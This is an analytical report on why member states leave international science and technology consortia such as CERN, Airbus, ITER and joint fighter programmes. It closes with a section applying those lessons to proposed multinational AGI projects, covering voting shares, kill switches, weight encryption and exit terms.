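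Weyrauch tested this on democracies between 1965 and 2014. Coalition governments were no more or less likely to leave than single-party governments, and the number of parties in a coalition made no clear difference. Disagreement among the ministers responsible for foreign and economic relations did matter. When these ministers came from parties with different views on international cooperation, a country was less likely to leave if its policies differed greatly from those of the other members, and more likely to leave if its policies differed little. He suggests that one party can push through an exit that nobody else is paying much attention to, whereas a well-known grievance leads to a debate in which any coalition partner can object.

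The evidence for this is tentative. The effect disappeared when he included all the coalition parties, and he used the same United Nations votes to identify dissatisfied members. In consortia, the science, defence and finance ministers may also matter more than the foreign minister. Still, the pattern resembles what happened in Austria, where one minister announced that the country would leave CERN, although no dispute with CERN had prompted this, and a coalition partner stopped him.

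Vabulas's explanation of why countries drop their threats also allows for politics at home. She told Khan that they have a change of heart, a change of government or some progress in their talks, and only the last of these clearly concerns the bargain.

### Sixteen decisions to leave

The table lists decisions by one member to leave a project, try to leave it or refuse to join a new stage. The terms count as changed if the cost, the member's share or role, its alternatives to the project or its freedom to leave had changed in roughly the previous two years. A member counts as having a new governing party if a different party had taken over the leadership of its government in the same period. The table omits the end of the Franco-German fighter project because the two governments announced it together.

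| Member, project and year | Had the terms changed? | New governing party? | Other pressure | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yugoslavia, CERN, 1961 | Yes, ban on leaving ended | No | Trouble paying dues | Did not return |
| Britain, Concorde, 1964 | Yes, estimate nearly doubled | Yes | Payments deficit | Stayed |
| Spain, CERN, 1968 | Yes, discount ended | No | Trouble paying dues | Returned in 1983 |
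| Britain, 300 GeV accelerator, 1968 | No | No | Devaluation | Joined in 1970 |
| Britain, ELDO, 1969 | Yes, costs rose | No | Devaluation | Joined ESA in 1975 |
| Britain, Airbus, 1969 | Yes, lost the engine | No | Weak finances | Returned in 1979 |
| United States, solar mission, 1981 | No | Yes | Budget cuts | Kept a smaller role |
| France, European fighter, 1985 | Yes, own aircraft under way | No | None | Built the Rafale |
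| Britain, CERN, 1985 | No | No | Tight science budget | Stayed, with a lower share |
| Germany, Eurofighter, 1992 | Unclear | No | Cost of reunification | Stayed, with a smaller order |
| United States, ITER, 1998 | Yes, construction bill due | No | Shrinking fusion budget | Returned in 2003 |
| Austria, CERN, 2009 | No | No | Minister's other plans | Reversed in eleven days |
| United States, ExoMars, 2012 | No | No | Budget cuts | Rejoined |
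| Britain, ITER, 2020 | No | No | Departure from the EU | Has not returned |
| Czech Republic, Dubna, 2022 | No | Yes | Invasion of Ukraine | Has not returned |
| United States, Gateway, 2026 | No | Yes | New plan for the Moon | Has not returned |

The terms had changed in seven cases and had not in eight, so a simple count does not favor either explanation. A new party had come to power before only four of the decisions. Budget pressure was much more common, appearing in eleven. But governments are often short of money, and the table does not list the projects they kept funding, so it cannot show whether budget pressure makes withdrawal more likely.

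The five CERN cases are easier to compare because the same treaty applied to all of them. Yugoslavia and Spain left after their terms had changed. Britain in 1968 and 1985 and Austria in 2009 faced much the same terms as before, and all three ended up in the programme they had refused or threatened to leave. This suggests an exit driven only by politics at home is easier to reverse. But Yugoslavia and Spain were also poorer, and may have stayed out because they could not afford to return.

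Six of the twelve departures or refusals that took effect ended in a return, about the same proportion as in the wider statistics. In each case the member came back to something cheaper, more predictable or more flexible, as the bargain explanation predicts. But years had usually passed, and politics had changed too. Spain, a dictatorship when it left CERN, had become a democracy by the time it returned, and Britain joined the 300 GeV accelerator under a Conservative government after a Labour one had refused.

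Airbus is the clearest case of a member returning because of the bargain. Labour was in power both when Britain left and when British Aerospace joined, so a change of governing party does not explain the return. By 1978 Airbus was offering a full partnership, with a veto, for a modest entry fee, while Boeing was offering subcontracting work.

### Austria and the American return to ITER

Austria's plan to leave CERN is the best evidence for politics at home, because nothing at CERN had become worse. The science minister had found five other projects to join, which arguably improved Austria's outside option, but those projects were still available when the chancellor's party ended the plan eleven days later. Only the level of opposition the minister faced at home had changed.

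The American departure from ITER fits the bargain explanation better than the political one. When Congress ended participation in 1998, the president and the majority party in the House had been the same for more than three years. But the size of the next contribution had changed, because the partners were about to decide on construction. The United States rejoined when its money would buy about twice as large a share.

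The cheaper design had been ready for more than a year when President Bush brought the United States back into ITER, so price alone does not explain the timing. Politics at home also explains why Congress cut ITER's funding in 2007, when the agreement was two months old and its terms had not changed.

### One government and four projects

Between 1964 and 1969 Harold Wilson's Labour government tried to leave Concorde, threatened to leave ELDO and then left its rocket programme, refused to join CERN's new accelerator, and withdrew from Airbus. The government had inherited a large balance-of-payments deficit and devalued the pound in November 1967. Its search for savings was behind all four decisions, so they are not independent evidence about joint projects.

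Canada did something similar in the early 2010s, when it passed an austerity budget and then left the World Tourism Organization, the International Tropical Timber Organization and the International Exhibitions Bureau. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find that clusters of withdrawals are more likely to come from one country leaving several organisations than from several countries leaving one.

Britain's decisions on the four projects varied with the terms of each. If the need for savings had been enough to make it leave, it would likely have left all four at about the same time. Britain stayed in Concorde because its lawyers expected France to win damages that could cancel out the saving. It stayed in ELDO in 1966 after its partners reduced its share, but refused to pay more when costs rose again in 1968. At CERN it could decline the accelerator without owing anything. It left Airbus after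 the project stopped guaranteeing a British engine, when a British airliner seemed cheaper.

This comparison is more useful than the count of sixteen cases because the government and its financial troubles were roughly the same throughout. Britain questioned all these projects in the same few years because it was short of money, but the terms of each project are a much better explanation of which ones it left.

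Britain was also dealing with many of the same partners each time, so leaving could have done it more harm. Schmidt's *Damaged Relations* examined the first unilateral exit from each of 222 multilateral treaties. Over the next seven years, the remaining members ratified 7.9 per cent fewer agreements with the country that had left. Countries outside the treaty did not react this way. The effect extended to other policy areas after exits from economic and security treaties. Britain's partners do not seem to have held a lasting grudge, since most of them were founding ESA with it by 1975.

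### Does one exit trigger others?

An exit raises costs for the remaining members, which could lead another to leave. This has rarely happened in consortia. No member followed Yugoslavia or Spain out of CERN, and Europe, Japan and Russia continued with ITER after the Americans left. The main exception is ELDO, the rocket programme, which Italy left in the same year as Britain. Italy had defended the project in 1966, so Britain's departure may have influenced its decision, but rising costs and failed launches gave both countries reason to leave. Several countries also left Dubna close together, but they were all reacting to Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

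The wider statistics on whether one exit leads to others are harder to interpret. The 2019 study found that one withdrawal made others more likely, and Weyrauch also found a strong link. He measured the number of exits from an organisation in a given year, which cannot separate a member copying another from two members reacting to the same event. The count may also include the exit it is meant to explain. By 2026 von Borzyskowski and Vabulas were saying that one exit does not usually prompt others unless a powerful state leaves.

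The main example of clustered withdrawals is the United Nations Industrial Development Organization. Britain left in 2012, and by 2017 eight other countries, including France, Belgium and Denmark, had left or announced that they would. A shared grievance can produce a similar cluster without any one country leading the way. Several countries left the International Whaling Commission, or threatened to, after changes to whaling quotas in 1959 and a ban on commercial whaling in 1982.

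It is also unclear how often an exit destroys the organisation. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024) analysed 532 organisations in *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* and found no general link between withdrawals and an organisation's end. When a founding member withdrew, however, the risk that the organisation would end the following year was about five times as high. Organisations ended in only 0.7 per cent of the yearly observations and founders withdrew 74 times, so this estimate must rest on very few cases.

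The same article links the withdrawal of economically powerful members to an organisation's survival, and suggests that their exit may prompt reform or remove an obstacle. The statistical support is weak. At the ordinary rate, fewer than one organisation would have ended in the year after the 100 such withdrawals. The estimate implies that none did, which could easily be chance, although the article reports mostly similar results over longer periods. An earlier draft, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, also found that an organisation was more likely to end when a larger share of its members left, but the published version no longer supports this.

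Under their definition, an organisation that merges with another has not died. ELDO merged into ESA, so it would probably count as a survivor, although that would be an odd description for the firms and engineers who built the upper stages of its rocket.

### How a shock turns a poor bargain into an exit

The two explanations work better together. A poor bargain leaves a member with little reason to stay, and trouble at home then determines when it tries to leave. In the earlier example of three partners, suppose a financial crisis makes every government more reluctant to spend, so that each payment feels 20 per cent larger.

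| Partner | Value | Payment | Payment as it feels in the crisis | Increase that would make it leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 48 | 57.6 | more than 46% |
| B | 40 | 30 | 36 | more than 33% |
| C | 25 | 22 | 26.4 | more than 14% |

The same crisis reaches all three, but only C now feels it is paying more than the project is worth. C would have stayed if there had been no crisis or if the price had been lower. The same reasoning applies to one government with several projects, as in Britain's case. It also helps explain why most dissatisfied governments stay in the treaty organisations Weyrauch studied, since they leave only if a large enough shock comes while they are dissatisfied.

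An exit fee increases the shock a member can absorb before it leaves. If C had to pay 5 to leave and also felt that payment a fifth more heavily, it would lose 6 by leaving and 1.4 by staying. Britain was in roughly this position with Concorde, except that nobody knew how large the fee would be.

Either cause can be enough to explain an exit. France left the European fighter project in 1985 without a crisis, because it could build its own aircraft and could not get control of the joint one. Britain lost its place in ITER because it left Euratom along with the European Union. That decision had little to do with the value of fusion research, and no plausible discount on the ITER contribution would have changed it.

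### What would prove this wrong

This account risks explaining any outcome. If a member with good terms leaves, one can say the shock was large, and if a member with bad terms stays, one can say it was small. To avoid this, researchers would have to measure the bargain before the crisis.

ESA's records of contributions and contracts could test whether budget crises push out members with little to gain. If they do, members with low returns should cut their subscriptions more than those with high returns when both face similar cuts at home. If the two groups cut equally, the terms matter less than the British comparison suggests. It would also count against this explanation if members usually left when neither their finances nor their politics at home had changed. The ESA test would be imperfect, because the agency tries to keep returns close together and a government may value a programme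 for more than its contracts.

The table is a poor substitute for such a test because it consists of cases that historians and journalists found interesting. Twelve of its sixteen decisions took effect, whereas governments abandon 80 to 90 per cent of their threats to leave treaty organisations. If consortia were similar and a threat preceded every departure, the twelve departures would imply between 48 and 108 abandoned threats, but the table has four. Many of the missing cases are probably members that complained about a bad bargain and stayed, so the table makes bad terms look more likely to drive members out than they are.

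Britain and the United States also account for ten of the sixteen rows, partly because their parliamentary records and government papers are easy to find and in English. The imbalance may also be partly real, because Vabulas names both, with Canada, among the countries that have most often left international organisations.

The most awkward missing cases are members that stayed despite both a worsening bargain and a crisis at home. ITER has several. Its members have been through rising costs, long delays, the 2008 financial crisis and many changes of government, and none has left. This may be because a departing member would owe debts, or because members can easily pay late.

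## Do strategic technology projects break up more often than basic science?

Comparing individual cases gives conflicting answers on whether strategic projects, whose results give their owners a military or commercial advantage, break up more often than basic science. ITER has kept all seven of its members since 2007, while France and Germany abandoned their joint fighter before anyone had built a demonstrator, which suggests that strategic projects do break up more often. The Centre for European Reform, a think tank, called defence the most "national" of all policy areas and wrote that decades of attempts to improve joint arms projects had met "depressingly little success". But CERN has lost two members and the Eurofighter none, which suggests that basic science is no more stable.

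### What a fair comparison would need

To compare breakup rates, a researcher would need a list of every project begun in both fields, including those that never found partners. France left the European fighter talks in 1985, before the governments had signed a development agreement. The Eurofighter therefore had four partners and no exits if counted from signature, but five partners and one exit if counted from the first talks. The Super Collider never found a large partner, so a list of consortia would probably omit it.

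The researcher would also have to count years of membership, because older projects have had longer to lose members. *X-Ray (or Post-Mortem?) of Permanent Structured Cooperation and Insights for European Cooperation* (Cordet, 2026) lists all 83 projects launched between 2017 and 2025 under the EU's Permanent Structured Cooperation (PESCO), in which groups of member states run joint defence projects. Nine of the 83, or 11 per cent, had closed by the end of 2025. But all nine were among the 34 projects that began in 2017 and 2018, which makes the share 26 per cent for that older group. Counting each project's years from launch to closure or to 2025, there were nine closures in about 390 project-years, or roughly 2.3 a year for every 100 projects.

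This rate can't be used for a comparison with CERN, because a project can close without breaking up. Two of the nine closed projects had produced what they set out to, and only three were developing a weapon or vehicle. A project that stays open may also not be working. Cordet found that only three of the 83 had achieved their objectives and that some were "empty". He suspects that governments launched some of them to help win EU research money.

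Records of older arms projects are worse. Heuninckx cites an estimate of 59 joint European programmes between the Second World War and the end of the century, 40 of them for aircraft, helicopters or missiles, but warns that other sources give very different figures. Thiem's *Introducing ARMCOL* describes a dataset of the joint arms projects that European governments have carried out since the 1960s. The dataset could help explain why some arms projects do better than others, but it doesn't cover colliders. Nobody seems to have compiled a comparable list for large science projects, and the statistics on withdrawals from treaty organisations include CERN but leave out most fighter programmes.

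Much of the research on joint arms projects therefore compares a handful of cases. *International armaments collaboration and the limits of reform* (DeVore, 2014), for example, compares five combat aircraft. *Why States Arm and Why, Sometimes, They Do So Together* (Anicetti and Krotz, 2024) criticizes the field for still lacking a coherent theory. The claim that strategic projects break up more often than basic science also rests on case studies.

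### Why strategic projects might be harder to hold together

The results of a strategic project are worth more to their owner if competitors don't have them. CERN's physicists publish theirs, so the members have little to fight over, whereas Dassault reportedly refused to share patents and sensitive information with Airbus for their joint fighter. But ownership can keep a member in, because a state that leaves a fighter programme may lose the aircraft, while one that leaves CERN can still read the papers. Disputes over ownership should therefore mainly drive out partners that could build the product themselves.

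Partners can also quarrel over who leads, as they did in 1985 over Dassault's role in the European fighter. A collider also needs a single design, but CERN's own engineers produce it, so no member country's companies have to work under another's.

Some governments join a project to learn from it, and a partner may learn enough to manage without it. In the early 1970s Germany paid half of the $24 million cost of an American reconnaissance radar, although all the work took place in the United States. American officials said Germany was buying technology and could not yet share the work, according to GAO's *Benefits And Drawbacks Of Participation In Military Cooperative Research And Development Programs*. In the best example of what can follow, European governments gained access to American satellite technology by joining Intelsat, and later competed with it through Eutelsat while remaining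 members. France, by contrast, did not need to learn from its partners before it left the joint fighter project in 1985, because Dassault already knew how to build a fighter.

Armed forces often want different equipment, as when France needed a carrier aircraft in 1985 and again in the 2020s. Hayward (1997), in *Towards a European Weapons Procurement Process*, found that NATO members rarely agreed on common requirements even when they all expected to fight the same Soviet army in central Europe. They had different military doctrines and budget cycles, and their old equipment wore out at different times. But Hayward noticed that European governments that struggle to agree on a requirement each seem satisfied with the same American weapon. If he is right, some of the disagreement must be about whose factories get the work.

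Firms that share a project may compete for exports. A joint fighter would have made Dassault share the export market it had built with the Mirage. Heuninckx reports that joint arms programmes have worked best when the firms complemented one another. Hawker Siddeley specialised in wings, and the other Airbus partners needed that expertise. Dassault and Airbus, however, both wanted the final say on the joint fighter's flight controls.

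Governments may also fight harder for control when the stakes are larger, as they were in the Franco-German programme. But large stakes are not unique to strategic projects, since ITER and the Super Collider were multibillion-dollar projects too.

GAO's review comes closest to separating these explanations, because it compares projects within a single defence department. The auditors thought cooperation had a much more promising future in basic research and exploratory development than in engineering development, where partners design equipment for a specific military use. Since all the programmes were military, strategic purpose alone can't explain the difference. Engineering projects may have looked less promising because they were closer to a usable product, or because they involved more money. The average American investment was about $23 million in the five engineering programmes then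 running, compared with $0.3 million in two basic research programmes.

The auditors based their judgement on obstacles such as lost jobs and conflicting requirements. They could not calculate how often each kind of programme failed, because the department's records generally did not identify programmes that had begun and ended before September 1973.

### When a common enemy helps

Strategic importance can also hold a project together. DeVore and Stai (2019), in *When Collaboration Works*, argue that generals and company managers often come to think a joint arms project no longer serves them, and that governments need a powerful reason, such as a shared threat, to overrule them. Allies also gain more from using the same equipment and have less reason to fear that a partner will cut off supplies. Clingendael's *Identity, Industry and Interoperability* (2022), a Dutch study of why European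 governments develop arms together, lists fear of American retrenchment and the wish to depend less on other countries among nine motives.

A common enemy gives governments a reason to settle disputes, and some of the cases fit this argument. Washington shared Intelsat partly to compete with the Soviet Union, and Germany tried to leave the Eurofighter soon after the Soviet Union collapsed. But France and its partners, all Cold War allies, failed to agree on a fighter in 1985, and France and Germany gave up on their joint fighter in 2026, four years after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. These two disputes were apparently too hard to settle even with a common enemy.

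### Strategic projects that lasted and science projects that did not

Airbus has survived for more than half a century even though its founders competed for work, exports and control. Intelsat kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for over a decade, although it began as an American Cold War project with a voting system that most of its members wanted to change.

The United States failed to find a major partner for the Super Collider, although the project had no military use and nothing to export. It left ITER while the reactor was still being designed. Joint space science has been even less stable, as Europe found with the solar mission, ExoMars and Mars Sample Return. Rivalry over exports or military requirements explains none of these decisions.

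Scientific projects account for ten of the sixteen decisions to leave compared earlier, but this does not show that they break up more often. Five of the ten concerned CERN, which has had a dozen or more members for most of seven decades and so has had far more chances to lose one than any fighter programme.

### Payment, organisation and numbers

Strategic and scientific projects also differ in how many members they have, how those members pay, and whether the members share one product or several. Any of these differences could explain why some projects last.

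| Project | Type | How members paid | Products | Partners | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERN | Science | Income formula | Several | 12 at first | Two left, one returned |
| ESA | Mixed | Formula and negotiated shares | Several | More than 20 | None left |
| Intelsat | Strategic | Quota, later share of use | Several | 19 at first | One withdrawal by 1981 |
| Airbus | Strategic | Negotiated workshare | One, then several | 2 to 4 | Britain left and returned |
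| Super Collider | Science | Negotiated | One | No large partner | Cancelled |
| ITER | Science | Negotiated, mostly in kind | One | 4, later 7 | United States left and returned |
| Space station | Mixed | Barter | One | 5 | None left |
| ELDO | Strategic | Negotiated workshare | One | 7 | Two left, rocket failed |
| European fighter, 1985 | Strategic | Negotiated workshare | One | 5 | France left |
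| Eurofighter | Strategic | Negotiated workshare | One | 4 | None left |
| Franco-German fighter | Strategic | Negotiated workshare | One | 3 | Cancelled |
| Concorde | Strategic | Equal shares | One | 2 | None left |

Three of the seven strategic projects (ELDO, the 1985 fighter and the Franco-German fighter) split up or ended without a working product, and so did one of the three scientific projects. Adding Mars Sample Return to the table would give the scientific projects the higher failure rate. With so few cases, the table is not good evidence that either type is more likely to fail.

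How members pay does not distinguish the projects that lasted from those that failed either. Payment formulas worked at CERN and Intelsat, but Yugoslavia and Spain left CERN because they had trouble paying their share. Airbus and the Eurofighter lasted with negotiated shares of the work.

Research on the number of partners mostly measures delay. In *Collaborative projects and the number of partner nations* (2014), Hartley and Braddon found no evidence that joint aerospace projects with more partners took longer to develop, although their sample was small. Heuninckx also found little evidence that having more partners makes it harder to agree on requirements.

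Cordet's table provides a rough test of whether larger groups fail more often. Among the 34 oldest PESCO projects, four of the ten with three members or fewer closed without producing anything, compared with two of the 24 larger projects. Some of the small projects may have been small because partners had already lost interest, but the figures do not support the idea that larger groups are more fragile.

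The number of partners probably matters more for what happens after an exit. Suppose each partner has an independent 2 per cent chance of leaving in any year. With three partners, the chance that at least one leaves is about 6 per cent, and with twenty it is about 33 per cent. But if the shares are equal, one exit removes a third of the money from a group of three and only a twentieth from a group of twenty. A large consortium can therefore expect more exits and still be less likely to break up.

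The number of products best matches the pattern of break-ups in the table. None of the four consortia with several products broke up, while four of the eight with only one did. Britain left Airbus when the consortium's only aircraft was the unbuilt A300. Like CERN, ELDO had a convention and a secretariat, but it had only one rocket. A member of a consortium with several projects can refuse one and stay for the others, as at ESA, or accept a bad deal on one in return for a better one on the next.

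European governments have tried to bring this advantage to joint arms projects. Heuninckx worked for OCCAR, a European agency that manages such projects, and describes its principle of "global balance". OCCAR matches each country's work to that country's payments across all OCCAR programmes over the programmes' whole lives. A country that gets too little work on a helicopter can therefore get more on a missile, and the partners need not divide every contract in proportion to payment.

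### How far to trust the pattern

Organisations with several programmes look more stable partly because the comparison counts only exits from the whole organisation. Britain refused to join the 300 GeV accelerator project without leaving CERN, and ESA's members can drop most programmes without leaving the agency. If the comparison counted exits from individual programmes, CERN and ESA would look less stable, although their other programmes would still have survived.

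Governments may also create permanent organisations only where they already expect to keep agreeing, in which case the organisation would be more a sign of a stable partnership than its cause. CERN, ESA and Airbus also shared several member governments, so they are not really three independent successes. Having several projects does not protect an organisation from every shock, as the departures from Dubna after the invasion of Ukraine showed.

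The counter-examples are strong enough to reject the simple view that strategic projects are more fragile than basic science. The explanation based on the number of products fits them better than the alternatives do, but with twelve cases it is only a reasonable guess.

A narrower version of the original claim may also be right. A joint project is probably harder to hold together when its product is valuable to own and one partner can build it alone. The best evidence is the two failed fighter projects, but Dassault was the firm that wanted control in both, so it is hard to tell how much of the trouble came from building a fighter jointly and how much from having Dassault as a partner.

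## What proposals for a joint AI project take from these cases

A joint project to build advanced AI would have both features that probably make a consortium hard to hold together. The product would be extremely valuable to own, and the United States could probably build it alone. Researchers have proposed such projects anyway, mostly to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the economically useful work people do. They borrow from CERN, Airbus and Intelsat, but they have given much more thought to how members would join than how they would leave.

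### An Intelsat for AGI

Hadshar recommends early Intelsat as a model because the United States kept primary control while its allies gained real influence, and because it took only two years to set up. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a research note by the philosopher William MacAskill, turns the idea into a draft treaty. MacAskill expects many of the details to be wrong and does not currently plan to pursue the work.

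The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The last four matter to the supply of advanced chips. Other countries, including China, could join later. Members would buy shares in the project and vote in proportion to them.

| Holder | Share of equity | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| Eight other founders together | 15% | Yes |
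| All countries in good standing | 10% | Unclear for non-members |
| Later buyers | 23% | Countries only, not companies |

The United States could pass ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model or amending the treaty, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. To reach two thirds of the votes, the United States would need another 14.7 per cent, which the other founders could supply from their combined 15 per cent. Any four founders could block a major decision.

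This balance depends on who buys the remaining shares. If companies bought all 23 per cent and only voting shares counted, the United States would hold 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5 per cent, and would reach two thirds alone. The only check on it would then be the founders' separate vote, which the draft treaty text omits. The omission may be an oversight, but whether the allies had any power would depend on that rule.

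Members would also need the project's permission to train any model with more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations. To prevent an American takeover, leaders of all the founding countries would have access to kill switches for the project's data centres, half of which would be in the United States. The project would also encrypt its model weights, the numbers a model learns in training and needs to run. Each founder would hold a piece, and two thirds of them would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the weights.

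The draft treaty has no withdrawal article. Finke explains in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) that, under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state generally can't leave such a treaty without the other parties' consent unless the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. Britain had much the same problem with Concorde.

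The draft's closest equivalent to exit terms is its idea of "good standing". A non-member keeps good standing if it trains no large models without permission and does not attack members. It can then buy access to some of the project's models and receive a share of the profits. A country without good standing loses all AI-related trade. A member that only wanted to stop paying might therefore leave quite comfortably, but one that left to build a rival would face a heavy penalty.

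### European and worldwide designs

European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said in July 2024 that she would propose a European AI research council that would pool resources as CERN does (The Next Web, 2024). *CERN for AI*, a report by the Belgium-based think tank International Center for Future Generations (CFG), put the budget at €30–35 billion over three years. CFG's later report, *Building CERN for AI*, proposes giving member countries ultimate control, starting with EU and neighbouring states and partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. More countries could join later in separate tiers, to protect sensitive technology. AI researchers Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens argue in *The European Commission is playing with words*, published by Science|Business, that the Commission's own initiatives fall far short of what is needed.

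*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) also proposes a partnership without the United States or China. Members would contribute money, computing power, data or staff, and their licensing rights could depend on how much they gave. The partnership's hardest problem is scale. The United States has about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing power and the EU about 5 per cent. According to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency*, five American technology companies are expected to invest more than $700 billion in capital projects in 2026. The yearly share of the €30–35 billion proposed for a CERN for AI would be less than 2 per cent of that. Abecassis and colleagues argue that a partnership can get close to the leading companies through better methods without matching their spending, and that its members would still gain infrastructure and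 skilled staff if it fell short.

The most restrictive plan is in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, by Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023). Their consortium would be the only body in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. It would work in one highly secure facility in a neutral country, perhaps Singapore, and share the benefits among all states that signed.

These plans reflect a disagreement about what membership is for. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026), an analysis of China's proposed organisation, contrasts institutions for like-minded states, which give up breadth for cohesion, with institutions that accept weak common rules to include as many countries as possible. A training ban needs nearly universal membership, but secrets are easier to keep in a small group. Hausenloy and colleagues would admit many countries to the ban and few to the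 most advanced research.

Neither the blueprint nor the MAGIC paper sets voting weights or exit terms. Miotti's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), a separate draft treaty that would cap the computing power used to train AI, does include an exit clause. A state could leave on six months' notice if it decided that "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests, a formula used in nuclear arms treaties. Finke recommends four months' notice for a similar agreement, because the fastest construction of a leading AI data centre so far took about four months. A member could then leave in time to respond if a country outside the agreement started building one.

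Consortium treaties use notice periods to give the remaining members time to adjust. In a joint AI project with a training ban, the notice period would also need to account for the ban, because a departing member would escape it as well as its share of the costs.

### What a departing member could take

A member leaving a joint AI project could keep a copy of the weights and go on using the model, whereas Spain could not take any part of CERN's accelerators with it when it left in 1968. The remaining members would still have the model, but no longer exclusively, and they could not easily check whether the departing member had deleted its copy. Dassault had a similar fear about sharing its designs with Airbus, although Airbus would have needed years to turn them into an aircraft.

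Splitting the encrypted weights is meant to prevent this. With nine founders and a two-thirds rule, any six pieces would be enough to decrypt them, so up to three founders could leave without locking out the rest. No founder could decrypt the weights with only its own piece. But the project would have to decrypt them in some form to run the model, and a government that controlled the building might be able to copy them then. The United States would have half the computing power on its territory.

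Staff would be even harder to divide. Engineers who had worked on the project would know which methods had worked and which had failed. Hausenloy and colleagues propose non-compete clauses that would bar scientists who leave their consortium from working on similar projects. These might stop a scientist from joining a private company, but a government that had left to build a rival would be unlikely to enforce them against its own recruits. Abecassis and colleagues note that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. They hope that member governments can "call home" many of these researchers, but a government that quit the partnership could also call researchers home.

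The kill switches are a cruder defence. They would let the allies stop a partner that tried to take over the data centres, unless it had disabled the switches first, but they could also make the project fragile. If any founder could shut it down alone, and each had an independent 2 per cent chance of doing so in a given year, the chance of a shutdown that year would be about 17 per cent. A milder version would give each founder its own share of the chips and the power to destroy only those, but the United States would still have a large working share if the allies destroyed theirs.

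### An early lead that may grow

In 1964 Europe expected the American lead in satellites to shrink before the members renegotiated Intelsat's terms. A lead in AI could instead grow, especially if AI systems take over much of AI research. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that the leading project would gain more power over the rest of the world if progress were faster, lasted longer and depended less on outsiders. Nobody knows how far any of these conditions will hold.

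Suppose an interim agreement gives the allies benefits worth 10 a year for five years, and they expect 30 a year for the next five under new terms, for a total of 200. If their best alternative is worth 18 a year, or 180 over the same period, they should join. But if the United States has pulled further ahead by the time the new terms are negotiated and offers only 20 a year, the allies will receive 150 in total and would have done better to refuse at the start.

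The deadline for permanent terms in Forethought's draft is five years after AGI is developed or 2045, whichever comes first. By then the allies might have very little left to bargain with. The United States could also veto any amendment with its 52 per cent of the votes. The draft has no provision for what happens if the members miss the deadline. Hadshar acknowledges that a country whose dominance is growing may be less willing to give up later influence in exchange for early control.

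The proposers have two replies. Hadshar points out that the benefits of AGI could be so large that even a small share would be worth a great deal, which should make agreement easier. Forethought argues that countries left out of an American project could lose control over their future altogether. These are good reasons for the allies to join, but they give the allies little reason to count on better terms later, so the allies would do well to secure the safeguards they need in the first agreement.

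### Chips, companies and armed forces

The United States depends on its allies more for AI than it did for satellites. ASML, a Dutch company, makes machines essential for producing the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes the chips. Allies could threaten to withhold supplies, much as a partner in ITER could withhold a magnet. Forethought suggests that the threats may not need to be very credible, because the United States would keep control of most decisions and so give up little. But Hadshar notes that this dependence could end if the United States built its own chip industry or acquired enough chips to develop AGI. An ally that wanted a lasting say would therefore have to get it before delivering its supplies.

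Private companies own nearly all the specialised AI chips and employ most of the people who know how to use them, whereas governments had much more of the relevant expertise when they founded Intelsat. Under Forethought's proposal, the project would hire one or more existing developers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an American-led partnership between allied governments and companies. A contractor can keep a project going when its government loses interest, as Hawker Siddeley did at Airbus. But if the United States left an AI project whose contractor was American, the remaining members could lose their most important staff and much of their computing power at once.

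Military use also makes sharing harder. Intelsat's members could run separate satellites for national security without consulting one another. A similar exemption in an AI treaty could defeat the training ban, because a general model trained for an army could also do commercial work and AI research. Hadshar thinks a project could still work if full access were limited to a few close allies. She also suggests that AI might eventually help members check that nobody was using a shared model for military purposes.

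### Lock-in periods, exit fees and optional programmes

A lock-in period would stop members from taking what they had learned and leaving after the first successful model. But ITER's ten years would be a very long commitment in AI. Abecassis and colleagues project that the largest training run will cost about $6.6 billion in 2028, compared with $0.5 billion in 2025, although they warn that the method is unreliable. At that rate, a budget set 20 per cent above the cost of the latest run would be too small within three months. No finance ministry could sensibly promise a fixed share of such a bill for a decade. Finke says that states are more likely to break an AI agreement if it leaves them too little freedom, so a strict lock-in could lead members who would otherwise have left openly to stay and cheat in secret.

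A long notice period would also cause trouble, because a government that had to wait a year before leaving could use that time to copy files and recruit staff. The project could cut off the government's access on the day it gave notice, but a government that expected this would copy the files before giving notice.

Exit fees would be least likely to deter the members whose departure would matter most. Abecassis and colleagues expect a leading computing cluster to cost about $21 billion in 2028, so a member that still owed a tenth of the cost would have to pay about $2 billion to leave. That might deter New Zealand, but the United States would consider it trivial if it thought leaving would give it sole control of AGI.

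The penalty Forethought proposes, losing chips and AI-related trade, would hurt far more. But enforcement counts as a major decision in the draft, so the United States could break the training ban, remain a member and veto any penalty against itself. If it left, its former partners would have to cut themselves off from most of the world's AI industry to punish it.

Like the European Space Agency, an AI project could offer optional programmes, such as medical models, shared data or safety research. Making the main model optional would be much harder, since most of the other work would build on it. A member that declined to pay for the model would have no say over the project's most important decisions, and under a training ban it could not build its own. Separate budgets for each generation of models would at least let members reconsider as costs rose, although a member that stopped paying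 might lose access just as the models became most useful, despite having paid for earlier generations.

### Whether governments should build it at all

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues reject a joint project, along with several other plans. They argue that an international body would not know how to ensure that an AI much smarter than people reliably pursues human goals, because nobody does. They want the United States and China to lead a worldwide halt instead.

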